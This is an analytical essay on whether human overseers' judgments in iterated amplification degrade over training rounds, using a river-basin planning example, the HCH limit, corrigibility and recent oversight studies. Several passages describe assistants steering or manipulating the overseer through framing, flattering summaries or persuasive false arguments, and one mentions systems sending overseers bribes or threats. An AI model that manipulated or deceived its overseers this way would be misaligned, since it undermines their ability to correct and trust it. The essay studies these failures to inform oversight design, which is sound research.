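# Value drift in the human overseers of iterated amplification

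## How iterated amplification uses human judgment

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that no single person can do or check, such as designing a transport system or securing a large computer network. Paul Christiano developed it while he was a researcher at OpenAI. In each round of training, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of the current AI system, and a new system then learns to give those answers. Every later system therefore learns what counts as a good answer from human judgments. Value drift here means the worry that these judgments will get worse over the rounds, so that even a system that learned from them perfectly would learn the wrong thing. Judgments get worse in this sense when they move away from what the same person would stand by with enough information, enough time and no pressure.

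### Amplification and distillation

Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that lack a good training signal, which is a way to tell how well a machine learning system is doing. In Go the rules provide this signal, and in photograph labelling people can provide it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy as an example of a task where neither rules nor human judgment is enough, because one person cannot take in enough to judge a decision and the results take years to arrive. In such cases developers tend to use a proxy such as reported user satisfaction, and a system that optimizes the proxy strongly enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

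Iterated amplification tries to build the missing signal out of judgments that people can make. Call the person H, the base overseer; H may also be an organised group. Call the first assistant A[0]. It can be very weak. In the 2018 paper it begins by answering at random, so H does the work unaided and the next system copies H's simplest answers. The amplification step, written Amplify(H, A[n]), gives H a question together with many copies of the current assistant A[n]. H picks out useful sub-questions, sends them to the copies, reads what comes back and decides on an answer. This is slow and expensive. The distillation step therefore trains a new, faster system to produce the same answer directly, without the splitting and consulting. One round consists of both steps:

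A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

A reader's comment under Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, shows how fast the number of imitated humans grows. Suppose that A[0] is useless, that H consults two copies of the current model in each round, and that distillation is perfect. Then A[1] imitates one human, A[2] imitates a human helped by two copies of A[1], and A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans. The group has 1,023 humans after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty.

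The H in the formula is the same in every round. Cotra's pseudocode keeps the human in place throughout, and *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, an early critique, reads the scheme the same way. Some readers of Cotra's summary thought otherwise, because at one point she writes that the amplified system "takes over the role of H" as overseer. Her comparison with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that improved by training a network to predict the results of its own longer searches, shows why the human stays. AlphaGo Zero could always check itself against the score of a finished game. Iterated amplification has no score, so without H it would have nothing to aim at. Christiano and colleagues explain that what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how H combines the sub-answers, and combining them usually takes value judgments as well as facts.

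H does not have to answer every question personally, however. Christiano and colleagues record H's decisions in a sample of cases, train a second model to predict them, and use that model to generate most of the training data. The model needs new decisions from H throughout training, not just at the start, because the assistants keep changing and later rounds give H sub-answers that earlier rounds did not produce.

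### HCH, the idealised limit

If the rounds went on forever and distillation never made a mistake, the scheme would approach what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". At step zero, a human, H, answers alone. At step one, H can consult copies of the step-zero H. At step two, H can consult copies of the step-one H, and so on. HCH is the limit of this sequence. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes HCH as a massive tree of humans who consult one another. He also calls it the fixed point of amplification, meaning that a system that already answers as HCH would gain nothing from a further round.

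Nobody can build the HCH tree because, as Hubinger notes, reaching it would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. A commenter on Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* similarly points out that the limit needs infinitely many training steps. HCH is still useful because it excludes machine learning error, leaving only the people and the way their answers combine. Christiano once called it the best precise account he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", and his hopes for it assumed a human who is suitably prudent and wise. Hubinger hopes that a limit made entirely of humans, whose conduct the designers can control, will contain no source of optimisation except those humans. He grants that the outcome depends heavily on who they are and what policy they follow, and the value-drift argument focuses on this dependence.

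### An example: two plans for a river basin

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the scheme with two designs for a public transit system. A choice between two plans for a river basin has the same structure. Suppose H is an official who must choose between building a large dam in the upper valley and moving the levees back, which would let the river flood farmland in wet years and include compensation for the farmers.

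H, working alone, has a week with two long documents. She reads the summaries, the cost tables and the chapters on subjects she knows, and then she decides. She will miss things, but she knows roughly which chapters she skipped, and she is moved by familiar concerns: flooded houses, lost harvests, a village that would have to relocate.

In an early round she has assistants about as able as a junior colleague. She asks one copy what each plan costs over forty years, another which towns stay exposed in a severe flood, and a third who loses land. She now sees a page of short answers, and she can open the table behind any of them and check the sum. She still decides how to weigh the village against the harvests and how much a flood sixty years away should count. In the transit example, the corresponding judgments are which risks to accept and how to trade present costs against distant ones. Christiano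 and colleagues hope that the system will learn such judgments from H while it learns the facts.

By a late round the assistants are far more capable than H, and they produce the plans. Each plan runs to thousands of linked measures over a century, including reservoir releases timed to forecasts, crops that nobody has yet grown, a market in flood rights and the gradual resettlement of two towns. H cannot follow either plan. Copies of A[n] write her a page comparing the two, a forecast of life in the basin under each and, if she asks, a list of objections with replies. She may send any sentence to another copy for checking, but she gets back another short text from the same system. She may not choose the questions either, since Christiano and colleagues expect a sophisticated assistant to take over finding useful sub-questions and eventually to help with the weighing. H still gives the verdict,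 and the next system still learns from it.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* compares H at this stage to a king with all-seeing ministers. Whoever summarises the king's options and predicts their results can steer him by phrasing alone, even if every statement is true. On this account, the copies can steer H without conspiring if they all share a bias and are able to manipulate H.

### Corrigibility and the two human roles

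Christiano's reply depends on what the assistants are trying to do. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI system corrigible if it tries to help the people it serves, which includes helping them find out whether they built the right system, keeping them honestly informed, and leaving them in effective control of it and able to fix their mistakes. Others had often used the term more narrowly, for behaviour such as respecting an off-switch.

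This does not require a full understanding of the person's values. An assistant may misjudge how H weighs farmland against fish and still correctly predict that H does not want a misleading summary. Christiano considers that prediction fairly easy, and he argues that corrigible systems also tend to correct their remaining errors. He has also proposed low-bandwidth oversight, in which each overseer sees only inputs from a set small enough to check for safety.

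The assistants learn their corrigibility from H, though. A reply posted under *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* defends Christiano's approach but concedes that it depends entirely on H trying to be corrigible in the first place, and that it would fail if H were a religious fanatic. So corrigible assistants can protect H's judgment only if that judgment was good enough in earlier rounds to make them corrigible.

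Christiano distinguishes overseers from users. Overseers train the system's reasoning, and they are needed because nobody yet has an explicit theory of corrigible reasoning to program into the system. The finished system serves users and helps them work out what they "really" want. In his example, the overseer is a Google engineer and the user is a visitor to the company's website. During training, the engineer answers questions of the form "what should the agent do?", where the agent is working for the visitor. A selfish or careless engineer would therefore produce an agent that serves the visitor imperfectly, however sensible the visitor is.

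Christiano also suggests different remedies for overseers and users. For overseers, he suggests training, and ways of using people that tolerate their remaining weaknesses, most of which he thinks nobody can remove. For users, he suggests research on how people deliberate well, AI systems that are good at helping people clarify their wishes, and institutions that reduce the pressure on values. Changes in users' wishes under the influence of a finished product are also a serious subject, but value drift here concerns the overseers, whose errors enter the training of the system itself.

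### What researchers have tried

In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a hard-coded algorithm in place of the human overseer, H. They trained a system on five small computational tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, or applying a fixed reshuffling of 64 items many times. The algorithm split each problem into smaller ones. For example, it split the task of applying a reshuffling 2k times into applying it k times and then applying it k more times to the result.

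The method worked on all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower than ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions from the algorithm per task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of examples. This is fair evidence that the rounds can build on one another without an external score and without the training becoming unstable. The experiments did not test human judgment, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. Unlike a person, the algorithm could not tire, be persuaded or change its mind. The set-up also gave it the correct answer whenever it asked one of the simplest questions, which would not be possible for a person making difficult value judgments. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states that using an actual human "introduces complications"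 and that the team planned to do so but had not yet done it.

Something close to a single amplification step has since become an active research topic. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes giving human raters AI-written critiques of the output they are judging, and warns that raters "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might defer to the assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of assistance at the same laboratory on 1,918 factual claims from its Gemini models. An AI rater alone was right on 87.7% of the claims, and the majority vote of unassisted people was right on 80.6%. Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI rater decided the cases where its confidence was high and people decided the rest after seeing search results and quoted evidence. When people also saw the AI's explanation,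 confidence and verdict, they relied too much on the AI. Even showing only the evidence stopped helping once the raters had gained practice. This research study does not establish how Google DeepMind or any other laboratory rates its production models day to day.

A larger study with less encouraging results followed in October 2026, again with Jain as a lead investigator. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on safety-related questions. In one condition, an AI system split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, which is close to H's position in late rounds. Committee accuracy rose slightly overall, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that the AI model got wrong when working alone. This drop matters because an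 overseer is useful mainly when the AI is wrong. In one of the eight datasets, the AI had pre-filled 96% of the parts, so the raters there mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions observationally and cannot attribute the differences to the assistance.

Both studies measure how well people judge with help from a given assistant. A test of value drift would need to follow the same people through successive generations of assistants trained on their verdicts, which neither study does. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a run with real people over many rounds. Shi and colleagues still list iterated amplification among "proposed mechanisms" for oversight, eight years after OpenAI announced its plan to bring in human participants. This suggests that no such run has become a standard reference in the field, though a smaller or less noticed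 one may exist.

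## What value drift means for an overseer who does not change

The formula for iterated amplification has the same human overseer, H, in every round. Even if nobody replaces H and H's standards stay the same, drift is possible because the questions change. A judge who moves to patent law after ten years of boundary disputes can keep her principles and still begin to make bad rulings.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, supplies a notation for this. The post concerns debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, but the notation suits amplification equally well. It treats the human as a function:

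H: X → ΔY

Here X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. H returns a distribution because the same person may answer the same question differently on different days. In amplification, a question x has to include everything on H's page: the plans, summaries and sub-answers.

Let E(x) be the endorsed standard, meaning the verdict H would stand by after adequate information, enough time and freedom from pressure. Let μₙ be the distribution of questions that reach H in round n, and let d measure how far apart two verdicts are. The gap in round n is then

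Gₙ = the average of d(H(x), E(x)) over questions x drawn from μₙ

Value drift means that Gₙ rises with n. This can happen while H and E stay fixed, because μₙ changes. Suppose H errs on one per cent of the questions people ordinarily meet. If a trained system draws half of its questions from that one per cent, H now errs half the time, even though H itself has not changed. UK AISI distinguishes the natural distribution, the questions humans normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions trained systems send them. It warns that most of the induced distribution could fall inside the small fraction of natural questions on which H is wrong.

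A constant gap does not count as drift. For example, an official who undervalues fish by the same amount in every round gives the system a lasting fault, but the fault does not grow.

### Four ways for the gap to grow

Extrapolation error occurs when an unchanged H answers an unfamiliar question in a way that H would not endorse after more thought. The river-basin official has always said that a resettlement must "keep the village together". A late plan moves all the villagers into one tower forty kilometres away, where they will still be neighbours, and she approves it because it meets her condition. Nobody has misled her, but with a month to think she would have realised that she also meant the fields and the churchyard. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes the same danger for larger values, where an H who endorses friendship and love without defining them in enough detail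 may get a world in which some empty ritual has replaced them.

In corruption, an input changes H's judgment in a way H would not endorse. The official reads a summary of the resettlement that opens with a photograph of a smiling family, and the photograph sways her decision, which she would be embarrassed to learn. The assistant need not intend harm, since a sincere attempt to help can produce a moral argument that is persuasive but wrong. H as a function has still not changed, because the photograph is part of the input x and H always had this weakness.

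With carry-over change, the function does change. In round four the official accepts one small resettlement as a regrettable exception. By round nine she has approved a dozen and no longer finds them regrettable. She is the same person, but remembering her earlier verdicts makes her a different function, so the formula should strictly have Hₙ in place of H. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* adds that an overseer has a motive to manipulate overseers at higher levels if her views have shifted a lot and she doubts that they will make the same shift.

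Composite drift can arise even if every human answer is acceptable. Suppose five copies of H each read one report on the dam's safety, and each correctly says that the report triples the odds that the dam is safe. A sixth copy sees only the five numbers, multiplies them, and concludes that the odds have risen 243-fold. But all five reports rest on the same borehole survey, so together they are worth little more than one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives correlated evidence as a reason why existing ways of splitting up hard tasks may not work. Value judgments can also combine badly. H may approve two hundred measures that each take a tolerable amount of water from a wetland but together drain it.

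None of these is random noise. Suppose the endorsed verdict on a plan is "approve" and H approves it with probability 0.6. Asking H 101 times independently and taking the majority answer gives the right verdict about 98% of the time. If H approves it with probability 0.4, the same procedure gives the wrong verdict about 98% of the time. UK AISI concludes that repeated sampling can correct for noise, but that the only way to avoid a systematic error is to ask different questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues likewise warn in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when they oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

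Drift also differs from errors in the learned model. A model error occurs when A[n+1] fails to reproduce what H and the assistants did together, and developers can look for such errors by comparing the two on fresh questions. Drift would not cause any mismatch in that comparison. HCH, the idealised tree of consulting humans, contains no model error, but its answers could still be ones that H would reject on reflection. In a real training run, drift and model error would make each other worse. For example, a slightly mislearned assistant writes a misleading summary, H gives a bad verdict based on it, and the next system learns to reproduce that verdict accurately.

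### Can values be wrong about themselves?

All four kinds of drift are possible only if a verdict can be H's own and still be mistaken. In a 2018 online discussion, a reader asked Wei Dai, an independent writer on AI safety and decision theory, how a person's values could be mistaken. An image classifier that labels a bus as an ostrich is wrong because there is a fact about the bus, but the reader suggested that a person's value system is itself the ground truth for that person's values. On this view, the value system may be inconsistent or change over time, but neither would make it mistaken. If it fails to match an objective morality, designers should aim at that morality and not at anybody's values.

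Dai replied that a person's value function probably makes sense only in a small region of possible situations, and behaves more or less at random outside it. He thought it wrong to treat the random part as what the person really values. The reader doubted that any value system is free of arbitrariness, and added that they would be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random.

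Dai answered that some values do seem more arbitrary than others. He compared values that people learn in childhood about familiar situations with a value that someone holds because a cosmic ray struck their brain, and said that a random extrapolation is closer to the cosmic-ray value. The remark about indifference led him to suggest that people apply their values to a mental model of a situation and not to the situation itself, so if a situation is too alien to model, they have nothing to apply their values to.

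A person who is free to walk away may well stay indifferent in such a case, but H has to choose for training to proceed. If H is indifferent between two plans and picks the one on the left, that choice gets the same weight in the training data as one H firmly believes in. Letting H answer "I have no view" would help, but only where H notices the indifference. H may miss it, because reading a fluent one-page comparison can make a person feel quite sure.

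A question can be new to the overseer and still fall inside the region. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview about extending human concepts to new situations, Armstrong gives the example of a car painted a slightly different colour, where the only extrapolation is the trivial one that it is still a car. He says it is really not clear what to do when there are extreme changes in ontology, the basic categories one uses to describe the world. The official's first flood in a valley she has never visited is like the repainted car, new to her but no trouble to judge. A plan that replaces "resident" and "owner" with categories she has never used is more like a change in ontology.

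Explicit reasoning probably also enlarges the region. Image classifiers can fail on pictures that differ from their training pictures by changes too small for a person to see, whereas people have reasoned successfully about law, medicine and engineering in conditions far from those in which humans evolved. Dai's analogy between human values and machine learning models is weaker here, although he is right that reasoning can also fail, as when a wrong argument convinces people.

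Dai's claim has two parts. The more modest part is that H gives arbitrary verdicts on some questions. This could be shown without knowing the right answers, by asking H the same question in two wordings that H agrees are equivalent. If the verdicts differ by more than noise, at least one of them departs from what H would endorse. Passing the test proves little, since H may be consistently wrong. The bolder part is that the region where H behaves sensibly is small and surrounded by bad behaviour. This is a conjecture by analogy, and Dai himself said he was unsure how to think about it formally. Calling the region small requires a way to measure the space of possible situations. The argument about drift requires no such measure, only the claim that the questions H meets in later rounds often fall outside the region.

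### Three candidates for the standard

The reader's question also shows that "wrong" needs a standard, and there are at least three candidates.

If the standard is H's current verdict, the gap is zero by definition and drift cannot happen. If the standard is H's verdict in round one, every later change of mind counts as drift, including a change H makes after learning that the dam has a crack in it.

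Using H's verdict after reflection as the standard avoids both problems, because it allows H to be wrong today and to improve. But it is hard to decide what counts as adequate information or as pressure, and if H decides, any flaws in how H reflects become part of the standard. Dai's later post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) lists several such flaws, including a lack of interest in arguments against one's own moral beliefs and powerful people's habit of choosing advisers who reinforce what they already think. An overseer with that habit would think a flattering assistant provided good conditions for reflection. H's values may also contradict one another. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* argues that H will then settle the contradictions without any principle, and may lose a value simply because it did not come to mind at the key moment. Even careful reflection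 may lead to different verdicts if H meets the arguments in a different order. For questions like that, it makes more sense to let E(x) be a set of verdicts that H could stand by, so that drift means reaching a verdict outside the set.

A moral truth independent of H would be a stricter standard, because H could reflect perfectly and still be wrong. It would also give moral error the clear meaning that the reader found missing. But nobody can measure moral truth directly, so the designers would still have to find out what is right by having people think about it, which brings back the problems of reflection. Aiming at objective morality, as the reader advises, would therefore not remove human judgment from the training.

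### Telling corruption from moral growth

People's values sometimes change for the better, so a definition of drift that counted every change as bad would be useless. Two cases show how differently the standards treat such changes.

Suppose the forecasts of life in the basin come from detailed simulations of its 60,000 residents. At first the official treats the simulated people as rows in a table. By round twelve she thinks they may be able to suffer, and she refuses to approve a forecast that drowns them a thousand times to estimate the flood risk. Compared with her round-one verdict, she has drifted, but each verdict is right by the standard she held when she gave it.

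Reflection gives a more useful answer because it takes account of how she reached her new view. If she learned what the simulations compute, read the best case against the view and still held it a month later, her change is moral growth. But it is corruption if the assistants produced pleading letters from simulated children because earlier letters of that kind had won her approval. This is so even if the first route would have led her to the same conclusion, since such letters would move her just as easily towards conclusions she would reject. If there is an independent moral truth, whether she is right depends on whether the simulated residents can suffer and whether their suffering counts, not on how she reached her view.

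The second case is harder. The official used to worry most about the people in the two towns due for resettlement. An assistant argues to her that this concern is only a leftover of natural selection, which favoured creatures who cared about their neighbours whether or not neighbours matter. She can't answer the argument, and she stops caring about the townspeople. Losing a value through argument doesn't always mean that someone has been corrupted, though most readers will want to call this case corruption. Arguments of this form have a serious place in philosophy. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that some human values are epistemically defective because of how natural selection shaped them, meaning that people have no good grounds for trusting those values. They point out that these are arguments for drastic revisions to human values, and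 hold that an approach to alignment that can't handle them is incomplete.

We can use the reflection standard to test her new view further. Someone might point out to her that the same argument would undermine her love for her children, or that an evolved concern can still be a concern for something that matters. If these replies restore her old view, the assistant's argument had corrupted her by leaving them out. If she hears every reply, takes a year away from the assistants and still doesn't care about the townspeople, the change counts as growth under the reflection standard, which is a real drawback of the standard. Someone who believes in an independent moral truth can say she is wrong, but to correct her they would have to offer arguments, and she would judge those arguments with the same faculties.

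A commenter on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* raises the problem over a longer span. The commenter asks whether a series of steps, each of which seems reasonable to the people living at the time, could lead to a future that we would reject, and whether we would be right to reject it. The example is a population that has wired electrodes into its own pleasure centres. The commenter proposes giving somewhat more intelligent humans the facts and memories of both groups and letting them decide which is right. For people who seem damaged, the commenter proposes a rougher check of whether they could still survive as hunter-gatherers. The people with the electrodes would fail this check, but the official would pass, because she could camp in the hills while caring about nobody in the towns. The more intelligent judges might recognise the problem with her, but consulting them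 still relies on reflection.

Despite its drawbacks, H's reflective verdict is the most workable of the three standards. It allows for both error and improvement, and people can approximate it. A commenter on UK AISI's post asked how to check H's error rate by experiment when many of the questions have no ground-truth answers. The reply was that in some cases H's answers can be compared with those of a team with more expertise and time, which will be more accurate. A fallback, described in the reply as not amazing, is to raise the rate of human error that the post's debate method tolerates until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly. This would keep the system useful but wouldn't ensure that the true error rate is below the tolerated one.

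### The argument in five premises

With the endorsed standard understood in this way, the worry about value drift becomes an argument with five premises:

1. Later rounds put unfamiliar questions to H.
2. H's verdicts on those questions often depart from the endorsed standard.
3. Selection concentrates questions and answers where H errs.
4. Splitting questions up does not remove the errors.
5. Nothing fixed pulls the process back.

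If all five hold, the gap Gₙ can be expected to grow over the rounds, even if distillation is perfect and H never changes. Carry-over change would widen the gap further, but the argument does not depend on it.

Premises 1 and 2 are separate claims, because H might meet many unfamiliar questions and still handle most of them well. People disagree widely about premise 2. In the discussion of *Metaphilosophical competence can't be disentangled from alignment*, one participant argues that more than 1% of people could safely be amplified, and is baffled that anyone would expect 99.99999% of people to go wrong most of the time. Neither figure was measured, and the 1% is only a lower bound. Another participant points out that choosing the right people would itself take good judgment about who reasons well.

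Premise 3 turns occasional errors into frequent ones. A search for plans that H will approve favours the plans that H overrates, just as an auction tends to go to the bidder who has most overestimated the prize. If the questions in late rounds were merely new, H might err on a tenth of them, and the next system would learn from nine good verdicts for every bad one. The premise also limits the value of tests on ordinary questions, since a low error rate on the natural distribution is little evidence of a low rate on the induced one.

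The main hope on the other side is that H never needs to judge the hard questions directly. UK AISI describes scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes amplification and debate, as reducing hard problems to easier ones where people can rely on human judgment. According to Premise 4, this reduction does not remove the errors. Small questions may still contain whatever misleads H, and good small answers may combine into a bad large one, as with the five reports on the dam. Christiano treats the matter as open. His list of possible failures in *Prize for probable problems* (2018) includes amplification magnifying some kinds of error in ways that nobody can easily control.

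Premise 5 concerns what happens to errors once they are in the system. As a toy example, suppose every round adds one unit of error. If some process also removes half of the accumulated gap in each round, the gap levels off at two units however long the training runs. Without that process, twenty rounds produce a gap of twenty units if the errors all point the same way, and typically about four and a half if they point in random directions. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* holds that no such process exists, and describes the rounds as a random walk in the space of minds, guided at each step by imperfect local criteria and with no defined destination.

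Christiano argues that corrigibility moves the system towards H, because a corrigible system with only a rough idea of H's preferences will still try to build successors that are closer to H. Dai accepts this reasoning about the AI system, but argues that the overseer and the system together also form an agent, which may hold a distorted version of the overseer's true preferences. Corrigibility moves the system towards H as H is now, so the process will end at the endorsed standard only if something also moves H towards that standard. Dai says he does not know whether anything does.

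## Whether later rounds leave human experience behind

The first premise is that later rounds put unfamiliar questions to H. A question can be unfamiliar to the model, meaning that nothing like it appears in the training data, or to people, meaning that nobody has experienced anything like it.

A question can be new to the model but within human experience, or the reverse. Suppose the assistant in the river-basin example was trained only on plans for sea walls, and H asks it about an inland levee with cattle behind it. The question is new to the model, but any farmer in the valley could judge the answer. Now suppose H asks whether copying a person's mind would wrong the original. A language model has probably been trained on many stories and philosophy papers about this, but nobody has met a copied mind.

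### Questions that are new to the model

Researchers have measured this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Developers train a reward model to predict people's choices between pairs of outputs, then train the language model to score well with the reward model. As the language model changes, its outputs become less like the ones people rated. *D2PO* (2024) tracked how often a fixed reward model picked the better of two current outputs, according to the experiment's reference scores. In most settings its accuracy fell during training, and at some points it was about 50%, no better than chance.

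The usual remedy is to ask people about the new outputs. In the experiments of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people could label outputs throughout training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Continued labelling made an important difference for summarising text, but not for simpler changes of style. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes the problem as tractable, with some reservations. If developers train for too long between rounds of labelling, the system produces outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. Errors also become hard to correct once the system stops producing varied outputs, presumably because people then have nothing better to choose.

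Reweighting existing examples is an alternative to collecting new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks by retraining the reward model on existing labels, with more weight on examples that the current system is likely to produce. This can only help where some of the old examples resemble the current system's outputs.

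H supplies new decisions in every round of iterated amplification, which is the usual remedy for inputs that are new to the model. If "unfamiliar" meant only "new to the model", premise 1 would describe a problem that developers already know how to manage.

### Questions that are new to people

A new label records H's answer to a new question. If H has no basis for an answer, the label is a guess, and the next system learns it as accurately as any other label.

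Robotics provides some evidence that people can give poor labels even when researchers ask about the right situations. In DAgger, a robot-training method from 2011, people correct the robot in whatever situations its current policy leads it into. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) found that these corrections can be highly inconsistent, and suggested that the task makes mislabelling likely. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) adds that giving corrections in real time can be impractical. The robots' supervisors were in a position only loosely like H's. They could do the task themselves, and probably struggled because they had to comment on movements they weren't controlling. So these studies don't show that unfamiliarity makes labels worse.

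In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) treat the two problems separately. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and theirs concerns an AI research agent trained through debate. They argue that the agent's error rate will stay low during deployment if developers keep training it on new cases, and they call this argument straightforward. They also claim that human judges make few systematic errors on the questions that reach them. They expect this to be one of the most challenging parts of the case, and so far they can only suggest experiments that might support it.

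They also make the judges' work easier than H's. Their domain excludes questions that involve value judgments, and their example tasks would take a person 5 to 15 days in 2025, so a determined expert could redo one. In addition, continued training protects the developers only if a few bad decisions cannot do great harm before the next update. H's training can meet this condition because nobody builds the dam while H labels hypothetical plans, but the condition would fail if somebody built a real dam on the system's advice.

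Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments that appeared to show that simple methods help people check AI models more capable than themselves. They found that the evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve, so the experiments are weak evidence about H's position in a late round.

### Natural and induced questions

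H's error rate can rise even if H does not change, when the questions shift from natural ones to induced ones, which trained systems send. Suppose, for illustration, that H errs on 1% of natural questions. If a late system draws 40% of its questions from that 1% and the rest from questions that H answers well, H will err 40% of the time. Developers who test H on 500 natural questions would find about five errors, but they would find about 200 if they used 500 questions from the system's log.

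In this illustration, training has made the questions that H gets wrong 40 times as frequent. More generally, let ε be H's error rate on natural questions, and let w be the largest factor by which training has raised the frequency of any question. Then

H's error rate on induced questions ≤ w × ε

If ε is 1% and no question has become more than three times as common, H errs at most 3% of the time. A low natural error rate is therefore reassuring as long as the system's questions stay fairly close to the ordinary mix. But if the system asks a question whose natural frequency is zero, no finite w exists, and the formula sets no limit on H's errors.

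All the questions in the illustration are natural ones. People have long had to decide how much weight to give a rare flood, and they have often decided badly, so a system could push H's error rate to 40% without asking anything new. Such a shift in the mix is enough for premise 3, which is about selection. Premise 1 requires questions outside the natural mix, or at its far edge, where people have hardly any experience.

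Developers can measure the induced distribution by logging the questions the trained system sends. In amplification, the log would have to include questions sent to the model imitating H, because that model generates most of the training data. The natural distribution may be unknown, partly because it is unclear whose questions count. For the river-basin official, it could be the case files from her own career, or every decision that planners anywhere have made. H's error rate might be 0.2% on one of these lists and 4% on the other. Even with a complete log, developers would not know which of H's answers are wrong, so UK AISI treats any limit on the error rate as an assumption. It proposes a debate protocol that could still work if a small share of the answers were wrong.

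### The exchange between Christiano and Collman

In the question thread *AMA*, Christiano (2021) said he did not think any of his proposals rely on H generalising to unfamiliar kinds of question. He was replying to Joe Collman, who had asked about H's motives and argued that every H cares about some things more than the assigned task. H may answer diligently during training, but an accurate model of H would also predict what H would do if a direct answer seemed to waste a great opportunity, which might include deceiving the questioner for reasons H considers good. Collman expected that a great enough opportunity would lead any H to set the task aside, including the rational and altruistic people whom designers would most want to use.

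Christiano mostly did not consider this a major issue, though he was not sure exactly where he disagreed. His main reply was that developers collect human data on the kinds of questions that matter. If a system began to send its overseers bribes or threats, real employees would read them, the team would flag the model, and contractors would get coaching on the tricky cases. He described H as a process involving outside contractors, discussions about the labelling, and further discussions when people disagree. He also thought that H makes few value judgments, because the larger process built from H's answers makes most of them, and that H would not need to be especially creative or wise.

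Asking people about the questions that matter helps when a question is new to the model, but it does not give those people experience they lack. The supervised process helps more, because a puzzled contractor can ask a colleague and the team can set a case aside, which the official working alone cannot easily do. But if a late plan proposes a way of life that nobody has tried, the people who write the labelling instructions will also be guessing.

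Collman admitted that he had been thinking too much of an isolated human, and he agreed that his concern was not precisely about questions outside the training data. He restated it as a problem with what the data convey. The designers want to convey X, but the system receives the output of a human process that is trying to convey X, and it might infer things about that process from the pattern of that process's biases. He also doubted that training could cover every relevant situation, because a question asked after deployment may reveal the questioner's resources or motives.

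Collman replied that every decision is an implicit value judgment, at least when H can answer in free text. When an assistant asks the official which households would lose land, she may write two hundred words, and she has to decide whether to list tenants and whether to mention the churchyard. Christiano and colleagues give him some support in their 2018 paper, where they write that combining sub-answers usually takes value judgments as well as facts.

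If Collman is right, there are more value judgments to make, but people have long experience with ones like deciding what to put in a letter. His point supports premise 1 only when the small choice itself involves something new, such as whether the simulated residents count as households.

Collman and Christiano both left the question open. Collman thought his worry might disappear under closer scrutiny. Elsewhere in the thread, Christiano said that some really important questions still lacked a good write-up, including what people can verify and how "alien" the knowledge of machine learning systems will be. He also said he would not be surprised if life after very advanced AI stayed fairly normal and improved gradually, in a cautious way that people endorse.

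If he is right about the pace, human experience could grow along with the questions. People who have lived with a market in flood rights for twenty years will be able to judge a proposal to extend it. But training could easily move faster. Ten rounds might take a year or two, and by then nobody would have lived through even one dry decade under the new market.

### Plans, moral questions and manipulation

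*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that AI systems increasingly operate beyond what people can do unaided. It lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, three of which roughly match the different kinds of unfamiliar input that critics of amplification worry about. Limited expertise makes it hard to check superhuman plans, contested values make new moral questions hard to settle, and biased, context-sensitive judgment leaves people open to manipulation.

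| Input | New to the model? | New to people? |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman plan | Usually, until H has labelled similar plans | Its workings are, but its results may not be |
| New moral question | Not always, since people may have written about it at length | Yes |
| Manipulative input | Sometimes, if the trick is new | The method rarely is, though its strength might be |

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes how people could lose the ability to understand the workings of a plan. In its scenario, successive AI research agents each help to assess the safety of the next. Their assessments look like human ones at first, but increasingly use concepts and structures that people don't know, until the human researchers resemble a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. Some arguments might depend on patterns that an agent learned from vast amounts of data and that no person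 could follow. The scenario is a forecast, but it shows a plausible way for ordinary work to lead to unfamiliar questions.

The same could be true of the official's plans. She cannot follow how several thousand measures fit together, but she understands results such as floods, harvests and people moving house. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda assumes that an AI system's outputs have a quality that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can tell immediately. This assumption fits most of her plan, because after forty years people will be able to see whether the towns have stayed dry. So a plan leaves human experience behind when its results are themselves new, for example if half the basin's population would be simulated, but not merely because it is too long to read.

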